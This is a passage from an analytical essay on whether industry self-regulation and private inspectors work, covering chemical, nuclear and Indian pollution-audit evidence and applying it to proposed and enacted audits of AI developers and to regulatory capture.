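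The change between the versions is a reason to distrust the exact figure. The method also assumes that developing a cleaner process at one plant does not make it much cheaper for a firm to clean up its others, which is doubtful if the plants share engineers. Another instrument is whether the firm was already a member the year before, and whatever made it join then could still be affecting its pollution. But neither version shows members cutting pollution by more than a trivial amount. Even in the more lenient draft, the programme significantly reduced pollution at only about 1 percent of participating plants.

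### What outside certification added

King and Lenox suspected that the programme lacked "informed outsiders" who could detect and punish shirking. They contrasted it with the nuclear operators' own inspection body, which a federal regulator backed. The chemical association partly filled this gap by requiring third-party certification from 2005.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. After correcting for firms' choice to join, they found no statistically discernible average effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied certification's effect on the probability and severity of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. They compared the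 change at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other plants, to remove any trend that affected both groups, and also found no significant effect.

Certification may have modestly reduced serious accidents without these results showing it, because such accidents are uncommon. The codes themselves could plausibly explain the disappointing results. If they do not say how far emissions must fall, a firm can pass an audit by showing that it has a pollution programme with a manager and a set of targets, without emitting any less. Certification may also do little when a firm loses nothing it values by failing.

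### Accidents may be different

The evidence on accidents before certification is more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms between 1988 and 2001, and found fewer accidents among programme members. To account for firms' choice to join, the researchers used regulatory pressure over pollution, which could push a firm to join without directly affecting accidents at its plants. Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, describe the accidents as those that kill at least one person or put three in hospital.

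So the same programme seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution over the same years. Self-interest could explain the difference. An explosion injures the firm's own workers and wrecks its equipment, while most of the harm from legal emissions falls on other people. Investors also treat accidents as costly. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, examined 92 accidents and found that the shares of the firm responsible fell about 1 percent below their expected value within five days. They fell a further 2.6 percent if the accident killed an employee.

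Rivals also had a reason to care, since an accident at one firm could lower the share prices of others in the same business. Peer pressure to prevent accidents may therefore have been stronger than peer pressure to cut emissions. This account also fits the finding on certification, since an auditor's visit would have added little if firms already had good reasons of their own to prevent accidents.

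Other facts fit the self-interest explanation less well. Larger firms' shares fell by a much smaller percentage after an accident, and the programme's members were mostly large. The codes on plant safety may have contained more useful advice than the code on pollution. The two studies also use different instruments, so part of the contrast could come from the statistics. A sharper test would separate accidents that hurt only employees from releases that hurt the neighbours, at the same plants. If self-interest is the explanation, members should do better mainly on accidents that hurt only employees. For now, it is a reasonable hypothesis, consistent with the theory that firms prevent the losses they expect to bear.

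### The programme protected reputations

Responsible Care also aimed to improve the public's view of the industry, and it seems to have succeeded at this. Barnett and King followed the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations from 1980 to 2000. After each accident, they measured how far the other firms' share prices departed from their expected values over five days. They excluded Bhopal because it was so extreme, and fifteen accidents because they hurt nobody.

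| Period | Loss to other firms in the same line of business after an average accident |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (1980–1984) | About 0.3 percent |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care (1985–1989) | About 1.1 percent |
| Under Responsible Care (1990–2000) | Negligible |

To test whether investors were just forgetting Bhopal, Barnett and King added the time since the disaster to their model, and it had no significant effect. They also found that the protection depended on who had the accident. When a member had one, other firms suffered less than they would have before the programme, whether or not they belonged. Members got no extra protection from accidents at non-member firms. A firm could therefore have stayed out and benefited for free, and it remains unclear why so many paid to belong.

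Barnett and King think communication was the likely mechanism. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising and coordinated the response when something went wrong. One city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he had lost many of his fears. But Barnett and King did not measure how much firms told the public, and comparing periods cannot rule out every other change around 1990 as an explanation.

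Share prices reflect expected profits, so the result is compatible with two explanations. Investors may have learned that members were better prepared, which the accident study would support. Or they may have concluded that an accident was now less likely to bring stricter laws and angry customers, even though the plants were no safer. King and Lenox point out why an association might settle for improving the industry's reputation alone. Fishers who overfish reduce their own catch, so they have to protect the fish, but a chemical firm's pollution harms the rest of the industry mainly through public opinion, which an association can try to improve without reducing pollution. If the programme reassured the public without making plants safer, it also weakened the threat of legislation, one of the few pressures that might have made the programme work.

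### When firms keep their promises

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants that were subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 and had committed to regulating themselves. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance, and less likely to when they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions.

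The findings on threats and surveillance seem to conflict, since inspectors are themselves a kind of threat. Short and Toffel explain the difference by managers' motives. Managers who choose to police their own plant may come to see it as the right thing to do, whereas those who sign to escape a penalty have little reason to do more once the penalty is gone. A simpler explanation could be that regulators presumably threaten the firms they trust least, and those firms might have broken their promises anyway. Regulators should make fewer threats if threats destroy goodwill, but if threats merely bring in reluctant firms, regulators should keep watching those firms after they sign.

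Either way, the study does not support leaving firms alone. Heavy surveillance helped plants follow through, and Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement that deters. They also found that plants with poor records of legal compliance were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. This matters for Responsible Care, which attracted firms that polluted more than their peers, because a voluntary programme can recruit the members least likely to do what it asks.

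### From routine pollution to rare catastrophes

Nearly all of this evidence concerns harms that happen often enough to count. Catastrophes are so rare that researchers can hardly ever measure whether a programme prevents them. Suppose that 1,000 plants belong to a programme for ten years, and that each would otherwise have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster every year. The chance of no disasters in that time is about 37 percent if the programme has no effect and 61 percent if it halves the risk, so ten years without a disaster would be only weak evidence that the programme worked.

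Emissions are a poor measure of accident risk, because a plant can release little in normal operation and still store a large tank of poison behind a faulty valve. King and Lenox acknowledge that emergency planning could limit the damage from an accident without showing up in their data. Members' slow progress on pollution therefore does not mean they were also more likely to cause a disaster like Bhopal.

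The evidence on incentives probably carries over better. Plants had to publish their releases and anyone could compare them, yet firms that had promised to do better did not improve faster than firms that had made no promise. Outsiders find it much harder to see whether a firm maintains a backup system that it may never need. Firms can neglect that kind of precaution more easily, and there is no obvious reason why a promise with no penalty for breaking it should work better there.

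Barnett and King's study of accidents suggests the opposite, but only for accidents up to a certain size. A typical accident in their sample injured three or four employees, and much of the damage was confined to the company's site. Self-interest gives a company a strong motive to prevent such accidents, but that motive weakens as more of the victims are outsiders and as the total harm exceeds what the company could lose. A company's good record of preventing explosions that would wreck its own plant is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a far larger danger to other people.

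Small accidents also serve as warnings, because they are often the only signs of danger the public sees before a large one. Under Responsible Care, investors stopped marking down the whole industry's shares when a member had an accident. That was sensible if the plants had become safer, but if not, it greatly weakened a warning that used to cost every firm money.

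## Can private inspectors work when a state stands behind them?

The chemical industry's outside certifiers made no measurable difference, and they had little power over a plant that failed certification. American nuclear operators also pay for a private inspectorate, but a federal agency can close their plants. Their experience and an experiment on pollution auditors in India are the best evidence of what private inspectors need from a state.

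### From Three Mile Island to INPO

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from a reactor. The operators misread their instruments and turned down the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. Little radiation got out, but the owner lost a reactor that had been in commercial service for three months. The same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio eighteen months earlier. The staff there had at first made the same mistake, but nobody had warned the operators in Pennsylvania.

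Before the year ended, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards, spread lessons from incidents and inspect plants. Devanney's polemical blog post *Why is INPO far more effective than ...* stresses that no law or executive order created it. The operators fund it. According to Blandford and May's *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”*, INPO's first chief executive was a retired admiral from the nuclear navy, whose safety record the industry hoped to copy.

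About every two years, an INPO team that includes engineers on loan from other operators spends roughly two weeks at each plant, watching people work and comparing their practices with the best elsewhere. INPO then discusses its findings with the plant's managers and the company's chief executive, and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the grade from the public, but once a year it brings the industry's chief executives together and shows them how each other's plants have done. A chief executive with a badly run plant must therefore face peers who know about it and would suffer from an accident there.

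Blandford and May think INPO is so effective because it deals with workers, managers and senior executives. A plant manager may know that a pump needs replacing but have to rely on an executive for the money, and that executive may never hear about the problem.

A poor grade can also cost a plant money, because the operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Devanney claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which would make membership voluntary only in theory.

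INPO cannot close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can. This difference mattered at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's inspectors criticised the plant for years, but its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, did not fix the problems. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO, rather than the NRC, then went after the company's executives. The following January, INPO's president told the company's board that its management was not fit to fix the problem, and the two top executives soon left. Peer pressure had not been enough while the reactors were still running and earning money.

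Drawing on well over 100 interviews, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes this change in the industry as a surprising success for self-regulation, which he calls "communitarian regulation". The title refers to the operators' belief that the public would blame all of them for an accident at any one plant. Chemical firms also faced collective blame after Bhopal. But there were only a few dozen nuclear operators, so they were easier to monitor, and most were regional monopolies that could share what they knew without losing customers.

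### How much of the improvement was INPO's?

American reactors ran better afterwards. They produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000. Output measures reliability rather than safety, and a company could raise it for a while by putting off maintenance. But automatic emergency shutdowns also fell, from several a year at a typical reactor in the early 1980s to fewer than one by the late 1990s.

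The absence of meltdowns at large American power reactors since 1979 is weaker evidence of reduced risk than it seems. The country's reactors had operated for roughly 500 reactor-years before that year's accident and have operated for about 4,600 since. Even if the risk per reactor-year had never changed, a single meltdown would have had about a 10 percent chance of falling in the earlier period.

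It is harder to say who deserves the credit, because the accident also led to more federal rules and tougher enforcement, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*. All operators joined INPO and answered to the NRC, so no group of reactors was overseen by only one of them.

The Nation dates a political attack on nuclear regulation to the Republican Congress of the 1990s. If federal enforcement had been the main cause of the improvement, one might expect progress to have slowed then, but output rose faster than in the 1980s. This supports INPO's role a little. It also supports a third explanation, that idle reactors cost their owners more after several states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s.

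The NRC did not always check operators' work. In the 1990s, *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, a report by the watchdog group POGO, criticized the commission for not yet verifying 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators claimed to have made. Another 76 had not been made, at a minimum of 62 plants. Operators may still make most repairs when an agency takes their word for it, because they fear it will close a plant if it finds out they lied. I am wary of concluding from INPO's record that it could have managed without the NRC, and Peach Bottom suggests that it could not.

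### Making every operator pay for one accident

Devanney gives the Price–Anderson Act much of the credit for INPO. Congress passed the act in 1957 because insurers would not fully cover the worst possible reactor accident, and companies would not build reactors without a limit on their liability. As of 2024, each site had to carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion across the 95 reactors in the pool. Operators owe nothing beyond that, although Congress has committed to consider further compensation. In return for this limit, victims of a serious accident do not have to prove that the operator was negligent.

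Devanney calls this arrangement a "suicide pact" and argues that Three Mile Island made operators realise that they were each other's insurers. The pool does give them a reason to police each other. If a precaution at one reactor cut by 1 percentage point the chance of an accident that used up the whole second layer, it would save the pool an expected $150 million, but the reactor's owner would save only $1.6 million of that. The owners of the other 94 reactors would save the remaining $148 million, so together they have much more reason to insist on the precaution than the owner has to take it. A pool like this weakens each member's own motive for care and depends on the other members being able to see what that member is doing. INPO's job is to make that possible.

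Devanney's explanation is doubtful as history, though. In 1979 an operator could owe the pool at most $5 million per reactor, about what it would lose if the reactor stood idle for a couple of weeks. The NRC had just ordered several reactors of the same make as Three Mile Island's to shut down for modifications. Operators probably feared the regulator and public opinion more than this payment.

Critics say that the cap on liability makes operators careless. The cap limits by law what an operator must pay, much as a lack of assets limits what a judgment-proof firm can pay. The harm can far exceed the cap. The Japanese government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, roughly ten times the American pool.

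A liability cap reduces deterrence only for a company that could have paid more. Many operators hold their reactors in subsidiaries with few other assets, and the cap changes little for these because they would go bankrupt anyway. The owner would also lose the reactor, which is worth billions. The cap weakens deterrence more for large parent companies that courts might otherwise have held responsible. Researchers can't measure its effect by comparing American reactors with and without it, because the act has covered the commercial industry since its early days. The theory does suggest that, since neither the cap nor the pool gives anyone a reason to prevent damage beyond $15 billion, the only incentives to do so are the threat of losing the plant and the power of the regulator.

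### How Gujarat changed its auditors' incentives

INPO's members pay for its inspectors, but no plant can dismiss them and hire a more lenient team. Most auditors have no such protection. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much that protection matters.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat, India, have had to commission a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the state's Pollution Control Board. An audit firm may not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it can lose its certificate for filing false reports. But the plant chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), when a proper audit of a typical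 textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

To find out what the plants really emitted, the researchers sent engineers to repeat some of the auditors' measurements. For particulates, a harmful kind of air pollution, 59 percent of the repeat readings were above the legal limit. The auditors had reported only 7 percent above it. They reported most plants as just under the limit, perhaps because much lower readings would have looked suspicious or taken more work to document.

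The researchers then ran a two-year trial with 473 plants, about half of which they picked at random for a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, without announcing their visits. The paper calls these visits "backchecks".
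- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

| | Plant chose and paid its auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29 percent | About 5 percent |
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit | 73 percent | 39 percent |
| Repeat particulate readings just under the limit | 19 percent | 14 percent |

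False reports fell by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants where it worked under the new rules, so the drop was not due to better auditors joining the new system. The particulate readings show that some cheating continued.

Six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 or 0.14 when the analysis limits the most extreme readings. Hardly any more plants met the legal limits than before. The dirtiest plants cut back the most, while those slightly over the limit did little. Duflo and colleagues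 attribute this to the board's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The board did impose those penalties, cutting off water or electricity at about one in ten of the plants in the year before the trial. It had the same powers over both groups, but under the ordinary system it learned little from the audits and hardly read them. So the power to punish polluters does not guarantee that a state will get honest reports about who they are. The punishments still mattered, because accurate reports would have done little for the river if the board had never acted against anyone.

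The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and an auditor who feared the engineers' visits would still gain from a reputation for leniency if plants could choose their auditors. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus, because auditors' readings under the new system jumped when the bonus began. Even infrequent repeat visits can be effective. An auditor who invents results for ten plants, each with a separate 20 percent chance of a repeat visit, has only an 11 percent chance of escaping all of them.

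### Private inspectors for AI

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, proposes that governments license private regulators and require AI developers to hire one. The government would set a target, such as a maximum accident rate, and the private regulators would compete to find the cheapest way to meet it. A regulator that let its clients miss the target could lose its licence. The proposal aims to serve public goals with private expertise that governments often can't afford to hire. It suits harms that happen often enough to count, but with rare disasters the government would need a long time to tell a good private regulator from a bad one.

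Insurers could also act as private inspectors. They can charge careless clients more, require safety measures as a condition of cover, and pay for research. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) weighs these effects against moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care once someone else will pay. He also lists ways insurers have failed, such as underpricing risks to win customers and encouraging clients to comply only on paper or hide information. He expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than a firm's customers, because customers can already punish a firm whose product harms them.

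Trout recommends requiring the few leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised mutual that they would own together. The nuclear operators have a similar arrangement. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it owned alone. A mutual would have to set a price for disasters that have never happened. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would presumably benefit from more demand for AI insurance, though he notes that it did not fund the research.

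The proposal for AI audits by Brundage and colleagues goes into the most detail about the auditors. They want standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would oversee the system, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. Their model is the body created by a 2002 law to oversee the auditors of American public companies. Duflo and colleagues note that the same law did not require companies to rotate their auditors, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had argued for rotation.

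State legislatures have begun to act on such ideas, and Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Under the law, SB 315, the audits start in January 2028. Two California laws from that September do not go as far. SB 813 tells a state agency to publish criteria by 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations", and to consult groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors in case the state requires audits later, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* explained when the bill was under debate.

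| Scheme | Who chooses and pays the inspector | What the inspector may see | Who acts on a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | The developer, from a licensed list | Whatever the private regulator demands | The private regulator, which the government can strike off |
| Trout's compulsory insurance | The developer pays; a single mutual would leave little choice | Whatever the insurer makes a condition of cover | The insurer, by raising the price or refusing cover |
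| Brundage and colleagues' audits | Usually the developer, on standard terms | Models' inner workings, training, records and staff | The company's board and, in some cases, regulators |
| California (SB 813, AB 1405) | The developer, if it wants an audit | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Courts may consider the audit; the state can discipline the auditor |
| Illinois (SB 315) | The developer, every year | What the law's access rules cover | The state's Attorney General, through fines |

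### Who chooses and pays

In nearly all of these schemes, the developer chooses its inspector, as the plants in Gujarat did before the trial. The laws try to limit the harm this can do with rules on conflicts of interest. California's SB 813 lets a verifier charge the company it assesses a market rate, as long as the fee does not depend on the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 bars auditors from negotiating for a job with a client during the audit, and lets the state investigate auditors and remove them from the register (CalMatters, *AB 1405*). Illinois bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer.

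These rules do not remove the auditor's interest in being hired again next year. Gujarat also threatened to decertify dishonest auditors, but they kept inventing results until someone repeated their measurements and the plants could no longer choose their auditors. A state could do something similar for AI by charging developers a levy and assigning the auditors itself. It would face two difficulties that Gujarat did not. Few firms have the skills to audit a leading AI developer, so assignment would be far from random, and developers will object to showing their secrets to an auditor who may examine a rival next. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

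### What the inspector may see

Brundage and colleagues observe that access today usually depends on private contracts, and that developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. The Illinois law includes rules on auditors' access, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). SB 813 gives verifiers no right of access. They must report to the state each year on their methods and funding, but not on what they found in a particular system.

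Anthropic published a proposal in June 2026, summarised in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Evaluators would see the developer's full risk report and its most capable models, and would publish a review. They would have to keep trade secrets confidential but could otherwise say what they liked, including about how the developer had treated them. The right to publish matters because an auditor who cannot disclose a problem does not protect anyone outside the company.

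Repeat checks could work well for some parts of an AI audit. If the developer stores the exact version of the model that the auditor tested, a second team can run the same tests and compare the results, much as the engineers did in Gujarat. Judgments are harder to check this way. Two honest auditors can disagree about whether a company's managers take safety seriously, so a difference between their reports would not show that either had cheated. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a change to an AI system can make an audit misleading within days, whereas a plant's chimney changes little from month to month.

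### Who acts on a bad report

According to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a vendor's summary, Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and only the Attorney General can bring a case. A company with sales of $10 billion a year takes in $3 million in less than three hours. Developers may care more about the publicity from having to publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days, although Responsible Care's members had to publish their toxic releases and still improved no faster than other firms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for a power much closer to the NRC's, which would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

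The first versions of California's SB 813 would have rewarded developers for passing audits by protecting them from lawsuits over their certified models. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the protection as civil immunity. A draft of the bill would have had courts presume that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim could prove otherwise. Every developer would then have wanted a certificate, and the most lenient certifier would have attracted the most business. The protection would also have weakened liability in cases where the certifier had missed a problem. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to a lawsuit but does not decide it.

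Even an honest audit backed by strong penalties is limited by the standard the auditor applies. Gujarat's auditors compared each reading with a legal limit that the plant had no part in setting. Auditors in Illinois will check whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, so a company that promises little can pass easily.

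## When does state oversight fail?

The private inspectors in Gujarat and in the American nuclear industry relied on a public authority that could punish. Sceptics of regulation doubt that such authorities can do their job well. Kidd (2022) argues in *No Perfect Solutions for Market Imperfections* that officials cannot learn enough to set the right rules for something as complicated as an industry, and that they have interests of their own, which well-connected firms can exploit.

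Kidd applies the same tests to self-regulation. Firms know more than officials, which eases the first problem a little, but an industry that writes its own rules is even more likely to protect its established members, which worsens the second. He also accepts that control in advance may be the only way to prevent rare, enormously harmful events, though he warns that advocates will put almost anything they want to regulate into that category.

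### Promoting and policing the same industry

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to develop nuclear weapons, promote civilian nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946*, judges that these duties were in many respects incompatible and reports that the AEC gave most of its attention and money to weapons and promotion. The AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, published the history and employed Walker as its historian, which may have inclined him to fault the AEC. But he also credits the AEC with cautious assumptions and with requirements it imposed over the industry's protests.

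In January 1956, a group of utilities applied to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build a fast breeder reactor, a design that makes more fuel than it uses, within thirty miles of Detroit. The AEC's outside safety experts reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman told Congress he planned to attend the ground-breaking. The AEC refused to show the experts' report to Michigan's governor and voted three to one to approve construction. One commissioner explained that waiting for reasonable assurance of safety might delay a very important programme. The group still had to settle the safety questions before it could run the reactor. In October 1966, after the reactor had started up, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel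 melted, though nobody was hurt.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) later took money from safety research on existing reactors to develop more breeder reactors. In tests in 1970 and 1971, about 90 percent of the emergency cooling water ran out through a simulated break without reaching the core. The model core was only nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the tests did not show that real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even the congressional committee that oversaw it, while that committee and the utilities were pressing for faster licensing.

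According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed by 1974 that separate agencies should promote and regulate it. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and replaced it with the NRC, which took over its regulatory work, and a second agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

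Nuclear firms would probably not have policed themselves any better than the Atomic Energy Commission did. One executive called the commission's licensing a "Spanish Inquisition". General Electric and Westinghouse sold plants at a loss to win the market. In the late 1960s utilities ordered reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, although the industry's operating experience came from units of 200 megawatts or less.

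Sceptics of state oversight have a better case when they criticise the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) for promoting the nuclear industry. In 1957 General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on a plant in Illinois unless the government helped to insure reactors. Fear of liability was holding firms back, and the Price–Anderson Act removed much of that fear so that they would move faster.

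### Capture in theory and in Japan

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a rule transfers $100 million a year from 100 million customers to five firms. Each customer loses $1, too little to make reading about the rule worthwhile. Each firm gains $20 million, which pays for lobbyists and campaign donations. Politicians need votes and money, so the firms usually get the rule they want.

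Stigler thought that industries use their influence over regulation to obtain subsidies, keep out competitors, hold back substitutes and fix prices. He noted that the American airline regulator had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938. He also found that in the 1930s, US states tended to set higher weight limits for trucks where farmers owned more trucks, and where railways carried goods over longer distances and so competed less with trucks.

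His examples concern prices and competition, but the reasoning also applies to safety. The operator of a dangerous plant pays the full cost of a precaution, while each neighbour gains only a small reduction in risk, so the operator has more reason to lobby than any one neighbour does.

When a tsunami caused three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Parliament's Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012) called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO).

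The regulator and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to flood the site could cut off all its electricity, but the regulator never gave specific instructions to prevent this. Another official body had told operators that they did not need to plan for a long power failure, then asked them to write the justification. TEPCO also postponed its deadline for an earthquake safety review from 2009 to 2016.

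*Lessons From Fukushima* compares four investigations, including the parliamentary inquiry, and finds that the initiators of each expected the others to be biased. But TEPCO later supported part of the parliamentary account against its own interest, admitting in October 2012 that it had feared stronger precautions would alarm the public and lead to demands to shut its reactors.

A later review by the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026) contrasts two styles of regulation. Under the "homework style", the regulator sets tasks, and a plant that completes them counts as safe. Under the "objective-driven" style, the regulator sets a goal, such as preventing harm to residents in an accident, and the operator must work out how to meet it. The homework style makes it easier for both regulator and operator to ignore a danger that none of the tasks cover.

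TEPCO did no better on its own initiative. In 2008 its staff calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, but the company built no new defences. The peer-review body that Japanese operators had set up in 2005, modelled on INPO, did not correct the problem either. Tohoku Electric had the same weak regulator, but it had built its Onagawa plant almost 15 metres above sea level, and the plant survived a tsunami of about 13 metres. So a firm's own caution can make up for poor regulation, but people living near a plant cannot rely on its owner to be cautious.

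### Letting Boeing check its own aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft makers approve designs on its behalf, which saves it from hiring enough engineers to check everything itself. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Each time, false readings from one sensor caused a flight-control program called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. During development, Boeing had made MCAS about four times as powerful as originally designed, and key FAA engineers did not learn of the change.

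Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the 737 MAX had complied with the regulations. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, argued that two crashes of a compliant aircraft showed that the regulatory system itself was flawed, and blamed regulatory capture at the FAA. An earlier panel of outside experts had concluded that certification was effective and had argued against dismantling the delegation of certification work to manufacturers, according to FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*.

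Auditors at the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and Boeing did not give the employees who acted for the FAA enough independence. American airlines had an excellent safety record under delegation, so the mistake was probably delegating without understanding what was new and critical in the design.

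The FAA also made a serious error that had little to do with delegation. After the first crash, it estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

Self-regulation would probably have done worse, because Boeing itself already ran many of the checks that failed. The crashes cost the company around $20 billion, so it had strong reasons to prevent them, but its managers were hurrying to match a new Airbus model and seem to have misjudged the danger rather than accepted it. Firms may therefore fail to prevent even accidents that kill their customers and ruin their sales.

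Congress kept the FAA's practice of delegating design approval to company employees, but tightened it. A September 2020 House bill would have given the FAA more control over these employees and partly reversed decades of streamlining, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House bill takes aim at FAA’s delegation of oversight to Boeing* (2020). Similar reforms became law that December.

### When caution costs lives

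Regulators can also do harm by being too strict. The public blames an agency if a reactor it approved melts down, but if the agency delays a reactor and a coal plant runs instead, nobody can identify the people who die from the extra smoke. An agency that wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to demand too much. Stigler's theory does not explain this failure well, because it predicts that officials will favour the industry they regulate.

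American reactors became several times more expensive to build between the late 1960s and the 1980s. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen blamed "regulatory ratcheting", the repeated tightening of rules, for quadrupling the cost after adjusting for inflation. New rules often applied to plants already under construction, so builders had to tear out and replace finished work while interest mounted on their loans.

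Later research attributes a smaller share of the cost increase to regulation. Eash-Gates and colleagues, in a 2020 paper in *Joule*, found that "soft" factors such as the supervision of workers caused more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules were only part of the reason. Labour productivity at recent plants was as little as one-thirteenth of what the industry had expected. These findings do not establish regulation's exact share, because new rules can also create work for engineers and supervisors.

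Comparisons with the earliest plants can exaggerate the increase in costs. General Electric sold the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, or about $128 per kilowatt, and expected to lose money on it. Walker reports that General Electric and Westinghouse lost hundreds of millions of dollars on such contracts. Prices would have risen once utilities had to pay the full cost, even if the rules had stayed the same.

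Some of the delay came from a shortage of regulators. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent but its regulatory staff grew by only about 50 percent, so each employee had nearly five times as much work. The average construction permit review lengthened from about a year to more than 18 months. Hiring more reviewers could have shortened the wait without weakening any safety rule.

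Reactor costs rose in some countries but fell in South Korea, where a state-controlled utility built similar reactors one after another (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus 2016). South Korea also had a nuclear regulator, so costs do not have to keep rising under regulation. But in 2012 and 2013, investigators there discovered forged safety certificates for thousands of reactor parts, so the country's low costs do not prove that it regulated reactors well.

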